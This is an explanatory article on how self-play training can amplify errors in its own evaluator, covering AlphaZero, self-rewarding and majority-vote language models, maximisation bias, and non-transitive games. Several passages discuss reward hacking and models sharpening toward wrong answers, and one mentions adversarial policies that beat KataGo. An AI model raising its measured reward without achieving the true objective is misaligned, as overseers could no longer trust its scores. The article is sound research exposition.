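# How self-play training amplifies flaws in its own evaluator

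## How a self-play loop learns and where outside feedback enters

In self-play, an AI system trains on games or tasks in which it, or copies of it, fills every role. A chess program, for example, plays both White and Black. A language model answers a question and then grades the answer, or writes a problem and then tries to solve it. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs little or no human-made training material. It produced the strongest board-game programs of the late 2010s, and since about 2024 researchers have applied it widely to language models.

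In these systems, the *policy* chooses the moves or writes the answers, and the *evaluator* scores positions or answers during training. The evaluator may be a neural network that estimates who is winning, a model acting as judge, or a vote among several answers. The *true objective* is what the designers want achieved, such as winning under the rules or giving the correct answer. The evaluator only approximates this objective, so it will sometimes be wrong, and a system that learns from its own output can learn those mistakes. *Grounding*, which is information about the true objective that does not come from the learner's own judgement, can correct them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, points out that "better" in such a system always means better according to some evaluator, and traces every failure it catalogues to that dependence.

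### One AlphaZero cycle

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by starting from random play, with no knowledge of the games beyond their rules. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours of training on some 5,000 specialised chips (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

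A cycle starts with a position, s. The network takes s as input and outputs a list of move probabilities, p, and a number, v, which estimates how the game will end for the player to move, from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). So one network provides both a first draft of the policy and the evaluator.

The next step is *search*, which means looking ahead through possible moves and picking what the evaluator scores highest. (With language models, search usually means sampling many answers and keeping the one with the best score.) AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, running 800 simulations before every move in training. Each simulation follows one path from the current position down a tree of continuations. At every branch it favours moves that earlier simulations have rarely visited, that have a high probability in p, and that have so far led to positions with a high v. The network evaluates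 the position at the end of the path, and that value enters the running average of each move along it. Later simulations visit promising moves more often. After all 800, each available move's share of the visits becomes its probability in a new list, π, which is normally better than p because it incorporates the results of looking ahead.

The program samples each move from π, playing both sides until the game ends. A little random noise mixed into p at the start of each search makes the program occasionally try unlikely moves. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.

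Every position from the game now has two *training targets*, the values that the network learns to reproduce. The target for p is π, and the target for v is z. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to make this loss smaller:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. The second is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when p matches the search's visit shares. The last term penalises large parameters, which helps keep the network from fitting noise, and the constant c sets the strength of the penalty.

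Suppose the network gives a position v = 0.6 and the player to move goes on to lose. The value term is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56, a large error, so training lowers v. Suppose also that the position has three legal moves, that p is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and that the 800 simulations split 200, 560 and 40 across those moves, so π is (0.25, 0.70, 0.05). The cross-entropy term is about 1.10. Its minimum, with p equal to π, is about 0.75, so training shifts probability towards the second move. AlphaZero's full run made 700,000 such updates, each on a batch of 4,096 positions, and the newest network always played the next games.

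Of the two targets, the result z comes from the rules, while the visit shares π come from the program's own search, which relies on v throughout. If v overrates some kind of position, the search visits moves that lead there more often, and p learns to play them. Silver and colleagues note that tree search averages over many evaluations, so stray errors tend to cancel, whereas the older alpha-beta method passes the largest error up to the root. Averaging helps much less when v is wrong in the same direction about a whole class of positions. If training never corrects the error, that class is a *blind spot*.

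### Language models that grade themselves or set their own problems

Most tasks people give a language model have no fixed rules for scoring the result, so Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the model score its own responses. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written examples of instructions and responses, plus 1,630 examples of grading whose scores agreed with human rankings. After that, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each one three times, from 0 to 5, against written criteria, and the researchers averaged the scores. They then paired the best and worst responses and used direct preference optimisation to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The updated model wrote and graded the next batch.

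Human judgements of quality enter this loop only through the seed examples. The one other outside influence was Claude 2, another company's model, which compared outputs to help the researchers decide when to stop each round. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also uses a single model as actor and judge, with no external signal in the reward.

Evaluating answers by vote takes fewer resources than using a judge. Under a *majority-vote reward*, the model answers the same question many times and earns reward for the answer that most of its samples give. R-Zero, a widely copied system, applies this reward to questions it writes itself. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) classes R-Zero as the first "ungrounded" self-play approach of its type.

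When the model also writes the questions, the loop has two more roles, the *proposer* and the *solver*, which are often one model with two prompts. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the proposer writes a short program and an input for it. A Python interpreter runs the program and records the output, which the solver must predict. (In other versions of the task, the solver has to find the input or the program.) The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, apart from some penalties for bad formatting. The proposer earns 1 − r, where r is the solver's average success over several attempts, but it earns nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. For example, a problem that the solver solves in two attempts out of eight earns the proposer 0.75. This reward keeps the problems near the limit of what the solver can do.

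Python also filters out programs that crash. A filter that controls which self-written problems enter training is called a *data gate*. The gate in *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice.

Language-model loops also receive less detailed feedback than AlphaZero does. The 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang*, about rebuilding DeepMind's Go program from scratch, explains that tree search suggests a better action at every move, while simple reinforcement learning on a language model has to determine which of 100,000 or more tokens (word fragments) led to the right answer. When the whole text gets a single score, training can reinforce everything in a well-scored answer, including the bad steps.

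Self-play is an active research area in 2026, but a survey by Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, found the literature concentrated in domains such as code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Newer work extends the proposer-solver loop to other tasks. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies it to agents that use a search engine, and *SPELL*, by Yang, Shen and colleagues, applies it to questions about long documents, using one model that writes, solves and verifies its own tasks. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Levine, 2026) uses the loop at the very start of training, where a generator writes programs, a learner predicts the bytes they produce, and neither model trains on natural data. It is hard to tell how much the leading AI companies use such loops because, as Chen and colleagues observe, outsiders see only what the companies publish.

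### Where outside information enters

Outside information can enter a self-play loop through the final score, the positions or problems it trains on, and the opponents it plays. The systems differ considerably in which of these they allow.

| System | Final score | Positions or problems | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, by Silver and colleagues | Rules of the game | Its own games | Itself |
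| Self-rewarding model, by Yuan and colleagues | The model's own grades | Prompts that a fixed model writes from human examples | None; its own answers compete |
| Absolute Zero, by Zhao and colleagues | Python | Its own programs, after a Python filter | Itself, as proposer |

AlphaZero gets reliable outside feedback from the final score of each game. A lost game is recorded as a loss, however badly v misjudges a position. Chess and shogi games that ran past a maximum length counted as draws, but this is the only artificial part of the scoring, and a small one. By contrast, a model that grades itself may have no outside feedback once it has moved past its seed data.

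*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) is an intermediate case, which trains a judge alongside the proposer and the solver. Training the judge on its own scores could reinforce its biases, so the method fixes the ranking of each pair of answers in advance. The solver's answer ranks above the proposer's, and an answer assembled from solved subtasks ranks above one written in a single attempt. These labels can correct a judge that has gone wrong, but they rest on an assumption about which answer tends to be better, and nobody checks the individual pairs. The judge also starts as a reward model, a network already trained to score responses, so "zero data" is a more accurate description of the loop than of all its components.

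A game's result can correct v only in positions that the game reaches, and AlphaZero's games are a narrow selection of all possible ones. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018) that in shogi the program rarely played one of the two most common human openings, deviating on the very first move. AlphaZero is not necessarily weak in positions it rarely plays, and in chess it beat Stockfish from every popular human opening tested. But its flaws can survive in positions it never plays. Wang, Gleave and colleagues reason in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that self-play will already have found and removed the easy exploits, leaving those it does not reach. They found serious weaknesses of this kind in KataGo, a superhuman Go program.

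For language models, the equivalent is the stock of problems. Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 queries each and measured their variety with a score that estimates the effective number of distinct kinds. The most varied model scored 12.0 when given no examples, while prompting that drew on a set of seed tasks reached 29.1. Greater variety widens the range of problems on which a check could catch a wrong answer, though it does not make the answers right.

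Opponents are the least obvious source of outside feedback. When AlphaZero plays itself, z is the correct result under the rules, but the opponent has the same gaps in its knowledge. A bad move that neither side knows how to punish can keep winning. *Exploitability* measures how much an opponent trained against a fixed strategy can gain over the result of perfect play. A player can learn to beat its past versions without becoming less exploitable, because contests can be *non-transitive*, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Many self-play loops make the opponents only slightly more varied. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes a robot-control model that learned football in simulation against recent versions of itself, all from the same training run.

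### What counts as amplification

*Amplification*, in the sense that matters for self-play, is a gap between the evaluator's score and the true objective that grows with training. With both on the same scale, and averaged over what the policy produces after t steps, the gap is

G(t) = evaluator's score − true score

and amplification means that G(t) rises with t. (Alignment researchers also use the word for building strong answers out of solved subtasks, which is a different idea.) A gap that stays constant does not qualify. A judge that gives every answer half a point too much is wrong, but training cannot widen that error by favouring one answer over another.

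Pu and colleagues measure a gap of this kind directly. In one of their set-ups, the model answers each problem 16 times, and each answer's reward is the share of the 16 that agree with it. The gap is that reward minus the accuracy according to Python. In an invented example, eight answers give the same wrong output, six are right, and two each give a different wrong output. The average reward is about 0.40 and the accuracy is 0.375, so the gap is about 0.02. Training favours the most common answer, so all 16 answers could end up giving the same wrong output. The reward would then be 1 and the accuracy 0, making the gap 1.

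If the eight had been right and the six wrong, the same pressure would have raised accuracy to 1. This is *sharpening*, training that makes a model more confident in what it already preferred, and whether it helps or harms depends on whether that preference was correct. *Reward hacking* is raising the measured reward without achieving the true objective. *Collapse* is a lasting fall in true performance as training continues, and it occurs in some self-grading models. Amplification can occur without collapse, since the true score may still be rising while the evaluator's score rises faster.

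An average can also hide the problem, because AlphaZero's value estimates may be very accurate in the games it plays and far off in positions it avoids. A test for blind spots therefore has to include positions from outside those games. The difficulty is more basic for a model that grades itself, because computing G(t) requires the true score and a loop without grounding has only the evaluator's score.

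## Theory: what happens to a wrong evaluation inside the loop

An error in the evaluator can survive self-play training for several unrelated reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Theory covers four of them in enough detail to work through with small numbers: the evaluator is merely consistent with itself, voting reinforces an early lead, the highest of several noisy scores is selected, and evidence arrives too rarely or in the wrong order to correct a mistake.

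### An evaluator that only agrees with itself

AlphaZero trains v on the final result of each game. Many other programs instead look one or more moves ahead, evaluate the positions they reach, work out which of these best play would lead to, and train the evaluator to give the starting position the same value as that one. Researchers call this *bootstrapping*, because later estimates serve as targets for earlier ones. This helps because the learner gets a target after every move and doesn't have to wait for the game to end. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon came close to the best human players in the 1990s by learning this way, with real wins as the only reward.

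The trouble starts when the target contains nothing except the evaluator's own estimates. Take a simple game in which two players alternately remove one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Let v(n) be the value of a pile of n stones for the player to move. An evaluator that agrees with a one-move look-ahead satisfies

v(n) = max(−v(n − 1), −v(n − 2))

for every pile of two or more, and v(1) = −v(0), because a single stone allows only one move. The minus signs reflect that a position good for one player is bad for the other.

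Now set v(n) = 0 for every n. Both sides of the equation are zero everywhere, so the training error is exactly zero and further training changes nothing. The evaluator is also useless, because it rates every position as even and every move ties. (If the program records all values from one fixed player's point of view, the minus signs disappear and any constant works.)

Values can agree with look-ahead and still be worse than a constant. If v(0) is set to +1, the equation gives v(1) = −1, v(2) = +1, v(3) = +1 and v(4) = −1. These values are consistent, but they are correct for the opposite game, in which whoever takes the last stone loses. A program that used them would play well at that game instead of the intended one.

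Under the rules, a player who faces an empty pile has just lost, so v(0) = −1. The constant solution now fails at v(1), where look-ahead gives +1 and the evaluator gives 0. Each value follows from those of smaller piles, so only one solution remains: v(1) = +1, v(2) = +1, v(3) = −1, v(4) = +1, v(5) = +1, v(6) = −1, and so on. The same argument works backwards from the final positions of any game that must end.

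AlphaZero's loss function rules out the constant solution more directly. In a game without draws, the result z is always +1 or −1, so an evaluator that gives 0 everywhere has a squared error of 1 at every position, and any evaluator that separates winning positions from losing ones does better. This assumes that results vary. If weak early play ran every game to the maximum length and the scoring counted them all as draws, z would always be 0 and the constant would fit again. Scoring by results removes only the constant solution, and v can still be wrong because z depends on how well both sides played. Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program of the 1950s relied heavily on agreement with its own look-ahead, pointed out the constant solution.

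The equivalent in a language-model loop is a model that answers "7" to every question. Its answers always match the majority vote, so it earns the full reward. No useful model starts out this way, so it is more practical to ask where training leads from a realistic starting point.

### Majority votes and the growth of an early lead

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) answer that question with a theorem about the majority-vote reward, which is 1 for the most common answer (even if its share is below half) and 0 for any other. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new policy has moved from a reference policy. A larger β penalises that movement more heavily.

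The best policy for this objective has a known form. Take the reference policy's probability for each response, multiply it by e^(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. Responses with the majority answer have r = 1, so their probability gains a factor of e^(1/β), while all the others keep a factor of 1. If p is the majority answer's share before the update, its share afterwards is

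p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

In terms of odds, p/(1 − p), one full update simply multiplies the majority answer's odds by e^(1/β).

Suppose β = 1, so the factor is about 2.72. One wrong answer makes up 40% of the samples, the right answer 35%, and other wrong answers the remaining 25%.

| Full updates | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers | Average reward minus accuracy |
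|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% | 0.44 |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% | 0.89 |

The last column shows the gap G(t), which grows from almost zero to nearly its maximum in three updates. The formula doesn't include correctness, so a right answer that started at 40% would also have reached 93%.

The gains compound because the penalty in each round is relative to the current policy. If it were always relative to the original model, the optimum in this example would remain at 64% however long training ran. A fixed reference therefore limits the damage, but it equally limits the benefit when the leading answer is right. The gains also depend heavily on β. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and a single full update takes the wrong answer from 40% to more than 99.9%.

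Under the theorem's two assumptions, majority stability and effective learning, the majority answer's share converges to 1, so the model ends up giving only the answer that led at the start.

Majority stability means that the same answer wins every vote. This is a reasonable assumption with enough samples, because the most common answer in the sample is then almost always the model's most probable answer. He and colleagues normally draw eight samples and consider the result stable enough, but it wouldn't be in a close contest. With the shares in the table's first row, and assuming the other wrong answers are too scattered to win, the right answer would outvote the leading wrong one in about 36% of eight-sample votes and tie with it in another 16%. A few early votes like that could reverse the lead, and the sharpening would then favour the right answer. So when the model is nearly undecided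 on a question, its final answer depends partly on luck, while a large initial lead is much harder to overturn.

Effective learning means that every update raises the majority answer's share. This assumption is slightly too weak, since the share could rise at every step and still level off below 1. The proof uses a stronger condition, that each update covers at least some minimum fraction, η, of the distance to a full update. With full updates, the combined share of the other answers eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round, which is 0.37 when β = 1. If each update covers only a tenth of the distance, the factor is about 0.94, and halving that share takes roughly 11 rounds.

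Real updates are much smaller than full ones. He et al. checked their assumptions on four mathematics problems, training on each separately with 1,024 samples per step. On one problem, the majority share rose from 12.7% at the first step to 15.5% at the second, whereas a full update with β = 1 would have raised it to 28%. It still reached 39% by step 10, 91% by step 20 and 99.8% by step 50. The majority share passed 98% on the other three problems too, and the majority answer never changed. Four problems are a small test, but they suggest that small updates mostly delay convergence on the majority answer.

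The theorem also implies a ceiling on accuracy when training on many questions. If the model converges on its initially most common answer to every question, its final accuracy equals the share of questions for which that answer was right. Suppose a model's answers are right 45% of the time on average, but the right answer is the most common one on 60% of questions. Complete sharpening would then raise accuracy to 60% without the model learning anything new about mathematics. This gain probably explains much of the early success of majority-vote training.

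Accuracy can also rise and then fall during training. For example, the right answer might start with 80% of the samples on half the questions, while on the other half it has 20% and a wrong answer leads with 30%. With β = 1, the first full update raises average accuracy from 50% to about 52%, because the right answer quickly gains probability on the first half. After that, the losses on the other half outweigh the gains, and accuracy drifts back towards 50%. But the theorem treats each question separately, so it can't explain accuracy falling below the ceiling, as happened in one deliberately extreme run by He and colleagues that ended with zero accuracy on all three test sets. A likely reason is that one network answers every question, so an update on one question changes the answers to others.

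He et al. argue that sharpening also occurs under rewards based on a model's confidence. Their argument for these rewards is a proof sketch that covers only those under which a more probable response always earns more. Self-certainty, which rewards next-word probabilities for being far from uniform, isn't covered and needs a separate analysis.

A more favourable theory predicts almost the same dynamics. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a loop in which the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. When the penalty constant is 1, a full update squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Three answers with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% move to 46%, 36% and 18%, and two more updates raise the first answer to 58% and then 73%.

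Fu and colleagues track κ, which is 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely response, averaged over prompts. κ is 1 when the model is completely certain and grows as the model spreads its probability over more responses. In the three-answer example, κ falls from 2.5 to about 1.4. They prove that in hard cases a single round's failure rate is at least on the order of √(κ₀ log|Π| / n), where κ₀ is the starting value, |Π| is the number of candidate models and n is the number of samples. But the influence of κ₀ fades exponentially over repeated rounds, so more rounds can make up for a starting model that spreads its probability thinly.

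These guarantees depend on Fu and colleagues' definition of failure, in which a round fails on a prompt if the model gives its own most likely response a probability of no more than half. By that definition, a model that is 99% sure of a wrong answer has succeeded. The theorem's reward is also much simpler than the written grades in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, so the result doesn't transfer directly to judges of that kind.

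Stronger confidence is useful in practice when the model's most likely answer is right. Suppose the best two-word answer has a probability of 40% and is the only one that begins with its first word, while three worse answers have 20% each and share a different first word. A model that picks the most likely word at each step starts with the shared word, which has a probability of 60%, and misses the best answer. Once sharpening has raised the best answer above 50%, picking word by word finds it. Fu and colleagues prove that such failures can occur below 50%, which is why they chose that threshold.

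### Picking the highest of several noisy scores

Sharpening requires only that one option keep scoring higher than the others. Errors that vary randomly between options do damage differently, because search, like sampling many answers, picks the option with the highest score, which can be one whose score is too high by chance.

Suppose a position offers two moves, both truly worth 0, and the evaluator's error on each is independently +0.3 or −0.3 with equal chance. Each score is right on average, but the higher score is +0.3 three times out of four, because it is −0.3 only when both errors are negative. Its expected value is therefore (3 × 0.3 − 0.3)/4 = +0.15, although both moves are worth 0. The excess rises to about 0.26 with four moves and almost 0.3 with ten. This is called *maximisation bias*, and it comes entirely from choosing the highest score.

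The bias does lasting harm when the highest score becomes a training target. Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for each action in each state, uses the highest value at the next state as part of its target. Suppose every earlier decision also offers two equally good moves with fresh errors of the same size. Each step back then adds another 0.15, and the estimate ten steps back is 1.5 too high. In a two-player game, some of the bias cancels because an overestimate for the opponent is an underestimate for the player. With two moves for each side, the expected error two levels up is only about −0.04, compared with +0.26 if a single player makes both choices. A language model that grades its own answers has no opponent whose choices offset the bias.

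A standard demonstration lets a learner either stop with a reward of 0 or move to a second state. The second state offers many actions, each of which ends the episode with a random reward that has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Moving on is a mistake on average, but with so many noisy options, one usually appears profitable. At first, Q-learning moves on far more often than it stops. Random exploration makes it move on at least 5% of the time in this set-up, and even in the long run its rate stays about five percentage points above that minimum.

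Hado van Hasselt introduced *double Q-learning* as a remedy in 2010. The learner keeps two sets of estimates and updates one of them, chosen at random, at each step. The set being updated picks the action it rates highest, and the other set supplies that action's value for the target. In the two-move example, the second set's error is independent of the first set's choice, so it averages zero and the bias of 0.15 disappears. The method doubles the memory needed but not the computation per step. It can underestimate values, because noise sometimes leads the first set to pick a worse move, but in the standard demonstration it removes nearly all the harm.

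The remedy works only if the two estimates make independent errors. Suppose a judge adds a point for length, and a model's answers are all equally good, half of them long and half short. The model writes four answers to each prompt and is trained to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest, as in Yuan and colleagues' loop. Of the 16 equally likely combinations of long and short, 14 include both lengths, and in all 14 the preferred answer is long. So seven-eighths of the training pairs favour longer answers and none favour shorter ones. A second judge with the same fault would confirm every choice.

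Averaging several grades, as Yuan and colleagues' model does, reduces a judge's random error but not its consistent preferences. If the random error has a standard deviation of one point, the best-scoring of four equally good answers gets about 1.03 points too many on average. Averaging three independent grades per answer cuts this to about 0.59, but if the judge gives longer answers an extra point, that point remains. Random errors also raise the scores of different kinds of answers on different prompts, so they partly cancel over a large training set, whereas the effect of a consistent preference accumulates.

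Looking further ahead with an unreliable evaluator can make decisions worse, an effect known as *search pathology*. Dana Nau and Don Beal independently found this around 1980 in simplified mathematical games, using minimax search, which assumes that each side always picks its best move.

A small model shows how looking further ahead can amplify an evaluator's errors. Every position has two moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. It is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. If the proportion of lost positions, k, is the same at every level, then k = (1 − k)², which gives about 38%. Suppose the evaluator misjudges 10% of the positions at the end of the search, independently of one another. Looking one move ahead raises the error rate at the starting position to 11.7%, two moves to 14.1%, three to 16.0% and four to 19.3%.

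Lost positions are the main cause. The search recognises one only if it evaluates both replies correctly, so one move of look-ahead nearly doubles the error rate on lost positions, from 10% to 19%. The error rate on winning positions is lower, at about 7%, because an error on one branch doesn't always change the verdict, but this isn't enough to offset the increase on lost positions.

Later analyses by Nau and others confirmed that independence is the crucial assumption. In chess or Go, neighbouring positions resemble each other and a strong position usually leads to more strong positions, so deeper search normally improves play. But it can't correct a blind spot until it reaches the end of the game or positions outside the misjudged class.

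### When new games fail to correct old errors

Some overestimates correct themselves, as in a one-step problem, where the learner chooses an action, receives a reward and stops. If the evaluator rates a bad action too highly, the policy chooses it, the reward is low, and training reduces the estimate. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, call this *corrective feedback*. Acting on the mistake gives the learner the data it needs to correct it. An underestimate isn't corrected this way, because the policy avoids the action and so never observes the reward.

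Kumar and colleagues show that when targets are bootstrapped, even frequent visits to a state may not correct an error in its value. Their example is a tree with one state at the top, two in the middle and four at the bottom, where the rewards are. Each attempt starts at the top and passes through one middle state to one bottom state. A learner that chooses at random visits the top state four times as often as any one bottom state. But the top state's target depends on the middle states, whose targets depend on the bottom ones. While the bottom values are wrong, most of the training fits the upper states to wrong targets.

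A neural network adds another problem because it uses the same parameters for every state. In the tree example, changing the value of one state also changes the values of states that the network represents similarly, so an update towards a wrong target at the top can spoil a correct value at the bottom. If training starts with the bottom states and moves up, it reaches the correct values in a few rounds, much as the values in the stone game follow from v(0).

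Kumar and colleagues tested this on small problems for which they could calculate the optimal values, Q*. They measured the *value error*, the average distance between the learned values and Q* over the states and actions the current policy visits. They gave the learner every possible transition and varied only how much weight each one received, so insufficient exploration couldn't explain a failure. The value error still rose or fluctuated for long periods, and in some runs it levelled off well above zero, even though the network could represent the correct values. For long stretches, error tended to grow more in the states the policy visited more.

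Kumar and colleagues also prove that the delay can grow exponentially. In one family of problems with 2^H states, ordinary Q-learning needs a number of exact update rounds that grows at least in proportion to γ^(−H), if it converges at all, where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, γ^(−H) is about 190 for H = 50 and about 38,000 for H = 100. Their method, DisCor, gives less weight to transitions whose targets are probably wrong, and the number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially with H. On several robot-manipulation tasks, its final success rate was 50% higher than that of a standard method.

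The result depends on combining bootstrapping with a network that generalises between states. Q-learning that stores each value separately in a table still converges. Training on a mixture of stored past experience prevents some of the failures, but Kumar and colleagues still saw performance deteriorate after coming close to optimal. Robohub's *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020), an account of the same research, mentions an earlier finding that Q-learning did best when it trained equally on all states and actions. A learner can't do that until it has tried every action in every state, which is impossible in a game like Go.

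AlphaZero's value network avoids much of this difficulty because it learns from real results, but only for positions that its games reach. Suppose that a type of position arises once in 10,000 games. The attacker appears to be winning, but the defender has one winning move. The network underrates both the move and the position it leads to, and the win lies too far ahead for the search to reach. The same network plays both sides, so both sides undervalue the move, and the defender plays it only once in every 1,000 times the position arises.

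Ten million games then contain about 1,000 visits to the position and one refutation, with a 37% chance of no refutation. If the refutation occurs once and the defender loses the other 999 games, the defender's average result is −0.998, and training pushes v towards that number. The true value with best play is +1, so the error is close to the maximum possible. Yet v fits the training games well, with an average squared error of about 0.004.

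The position is rare partly because of the error. A defender that uses the same evaluator rates the position as lost and avoids it several moves earlier. If both sides instead entered it once in every 100 games, ten million games would include about 100 refutations, and training would be much more likely to correct v.

More exploration helps, though less directly than one might expect. The table shows the expected numbers in ten million games.

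| Training games | Visits to the position | Refutations played |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 1,000 | 1 |
| Defender tries the refutation once in 50 visits | 1,000 | 20 |
| 1% of games start from the position | about 100,000 | about 100 |
| Both changes | about 100,000 | about 2,000 |

With 20 refutations in 1,000 visits, the defender's average result is still −0.96, so the estimate for the original position hardly changes. The extra exploration helps one move later, because training now includes 20 games that continue from the position after the refutation, and the defender wins all of them. If those games raise that position's value enough, search begins to visit the refuting move, the policy learns to play it more often, and the average result climbs towards +1. Whether 20 games out of ten million are enough depends on how the network generalises from similar positions. If they are not,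 the extra exploration achieves very little.

Exploration also makes game results a noisier guide to good play. If the program plays a random move 2% of the time, about 87% of 100-move games will contain at least one. Longer refutations are harder to find, too. Suppose a position arises once in 10,000 games, and the defender must find two underrated moves in a row, each of which it plays once in 1,000 opportunities. The sequence then appears about once in ten billion games. Playing each move once in 50 opportunities raises this to once in 25 million.

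Starting games from the neglected position increases visits to it without adding random moves. But it is hard to know which position to choose, and a training error of 0.004 gives the designers no reason to pick this one.

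## Theory: why beating oneself does not prove a strategy sound

A program that plays an exact copy of itself scores half the points on average, however good or bad it is. To see progress, researchers have to compare it with other players, and its own earlier versions are the most readily available. Game theory sets strict conditions for when repeated wins over earlier versions are evidence of sound play.

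### What an equilibrium guarantees

In a two-player *zero-sum* game, whatever one player gains the other loses. A strategy may be *mixed*, meaning that it picks among its options at random with fixed probabilities. Let the table A list the first player's payoff for every pair of options, and let x and y be the two players' probabilities. The first player's average payoff is then xᵀAy. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, x* and y*, from which neither player can gain by changing alone:

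xᵀAy* ≤ x*ᵀAy* ≤ x*ᵀAy, for every x and y

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options has an equilibrium. The equilibrium payoff, V, is called the *value* of the game. A player who uses the equilibrium strategy x* averages at least V against any opponent, even one who knows x* in advance. This guarantee protects the player from doing worse than V, but it doesn't ensure that the player exploits an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each option a third of the time breaks even against everyone, including an opponent who always plays rock, whom a better-informed player would beat every time. With three players, or payoffs that don't sum to zero, an equilibrium strategy no longer offers this protection.

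In this notation, the exploitability of a strategy y is

exploitability(y) = max over x of xᵀAy − V

If a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1 and a loss scores −1, then V = 0. Against a player who chooses rock half the time and the other two options a quarter of the time each, always playing paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, and choosing each option with equal probability has an exploitability of 0. Each of these three strategies averages 0 against itself.

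Nobody can compute this maximum for Go, which has about 10^172 possible states. Training an adversary against a Go program gives only a lower bound, as Wang and colleagues point out. A successful adversary proves that a weakness exists, but training can also fail to find one that is there.

### Answering the latest opponent, or all of them

Suppose each round of training finds the best reply to the latest version of the program. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that starts by always playing rock switches to paper, then to scissors, and returns to rock after three updates. Every version beats its predecessor in every game, yet exploitability stays at 1.

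In 1951 George Brown proposed *fictitious play*, in which each player plays a best response to the average of the opponent's past moves. Julia Robinson proved that year that these averages converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Yuanhao Wang's *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) gives the exact number of times in a row each move is played in rock-paper-scissors when both players start with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. They play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on.

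| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.022 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 | 30,000 | 30,200 | 0.0022 |

The frequencies approach one third each, and at these points the exploitability after t rounds is 2/(3√t), so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

However, only the average becomes safe. In each round a player still chooses a single option, and repeats it in longer and longer runs; after round 900, both players choose rock 61 times in a row. An opponent who knows the method can win every round. *Approximating the Solution*, a UCLA course text, has an exercise on a different game where a player who anticipates such replies earns twice the game's value. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, behaves similarly in some games. *Fast and Furious Symmetric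 Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a family of games that generalise rock-paper-scissors, the average approaches equilibrium at a rate of about 1/√t when the fixed step size is large enough. Earlier work cited in the paper shows that the round-by-round strategies move away from equilibrium.

To benefit from Robinson's theorem, a designer would have to keep the old versions and draw one at random for each game, but AlphaZero uses only its newest network. The theorem also requires a zero-sum game and exact best replies, which no training method can supply in Go. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts how Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors in 1964 in which fictitious play never converges.

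Even where convergence is certain, it can be extremely slow, so a proof of eventual convergence isn't enough to determine how long to train. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error after t rounds always shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t. Yuanhao Wang refuted this with a ten-option game in which, after a prescribed first move, no ties occur and the rate is only t^(−1/3). *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then constructed, for every whole number k from 2 upwards, a game with a rate of t^(−1/k), with a computer-checked proof. In its 76-option game the rate is t^(−1/8), so halving the error eventually takes 256 times as many rounds. These games are artificial, and convergence may well be faster in chess or Go.

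### How cyclic real games are

Self-play relies on the assumption that a version which beats the last one also beats all the earlier ones. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo et al., 2019) proves that the results of any symmetric zero-sum game split into two parts. In the *transitive* part, each player has a rating and the result is the difference between the two players' ratings. In the *cyclic* part, where the assumption can fail, every player's gains against some opponents exactly cancel its losses against others.

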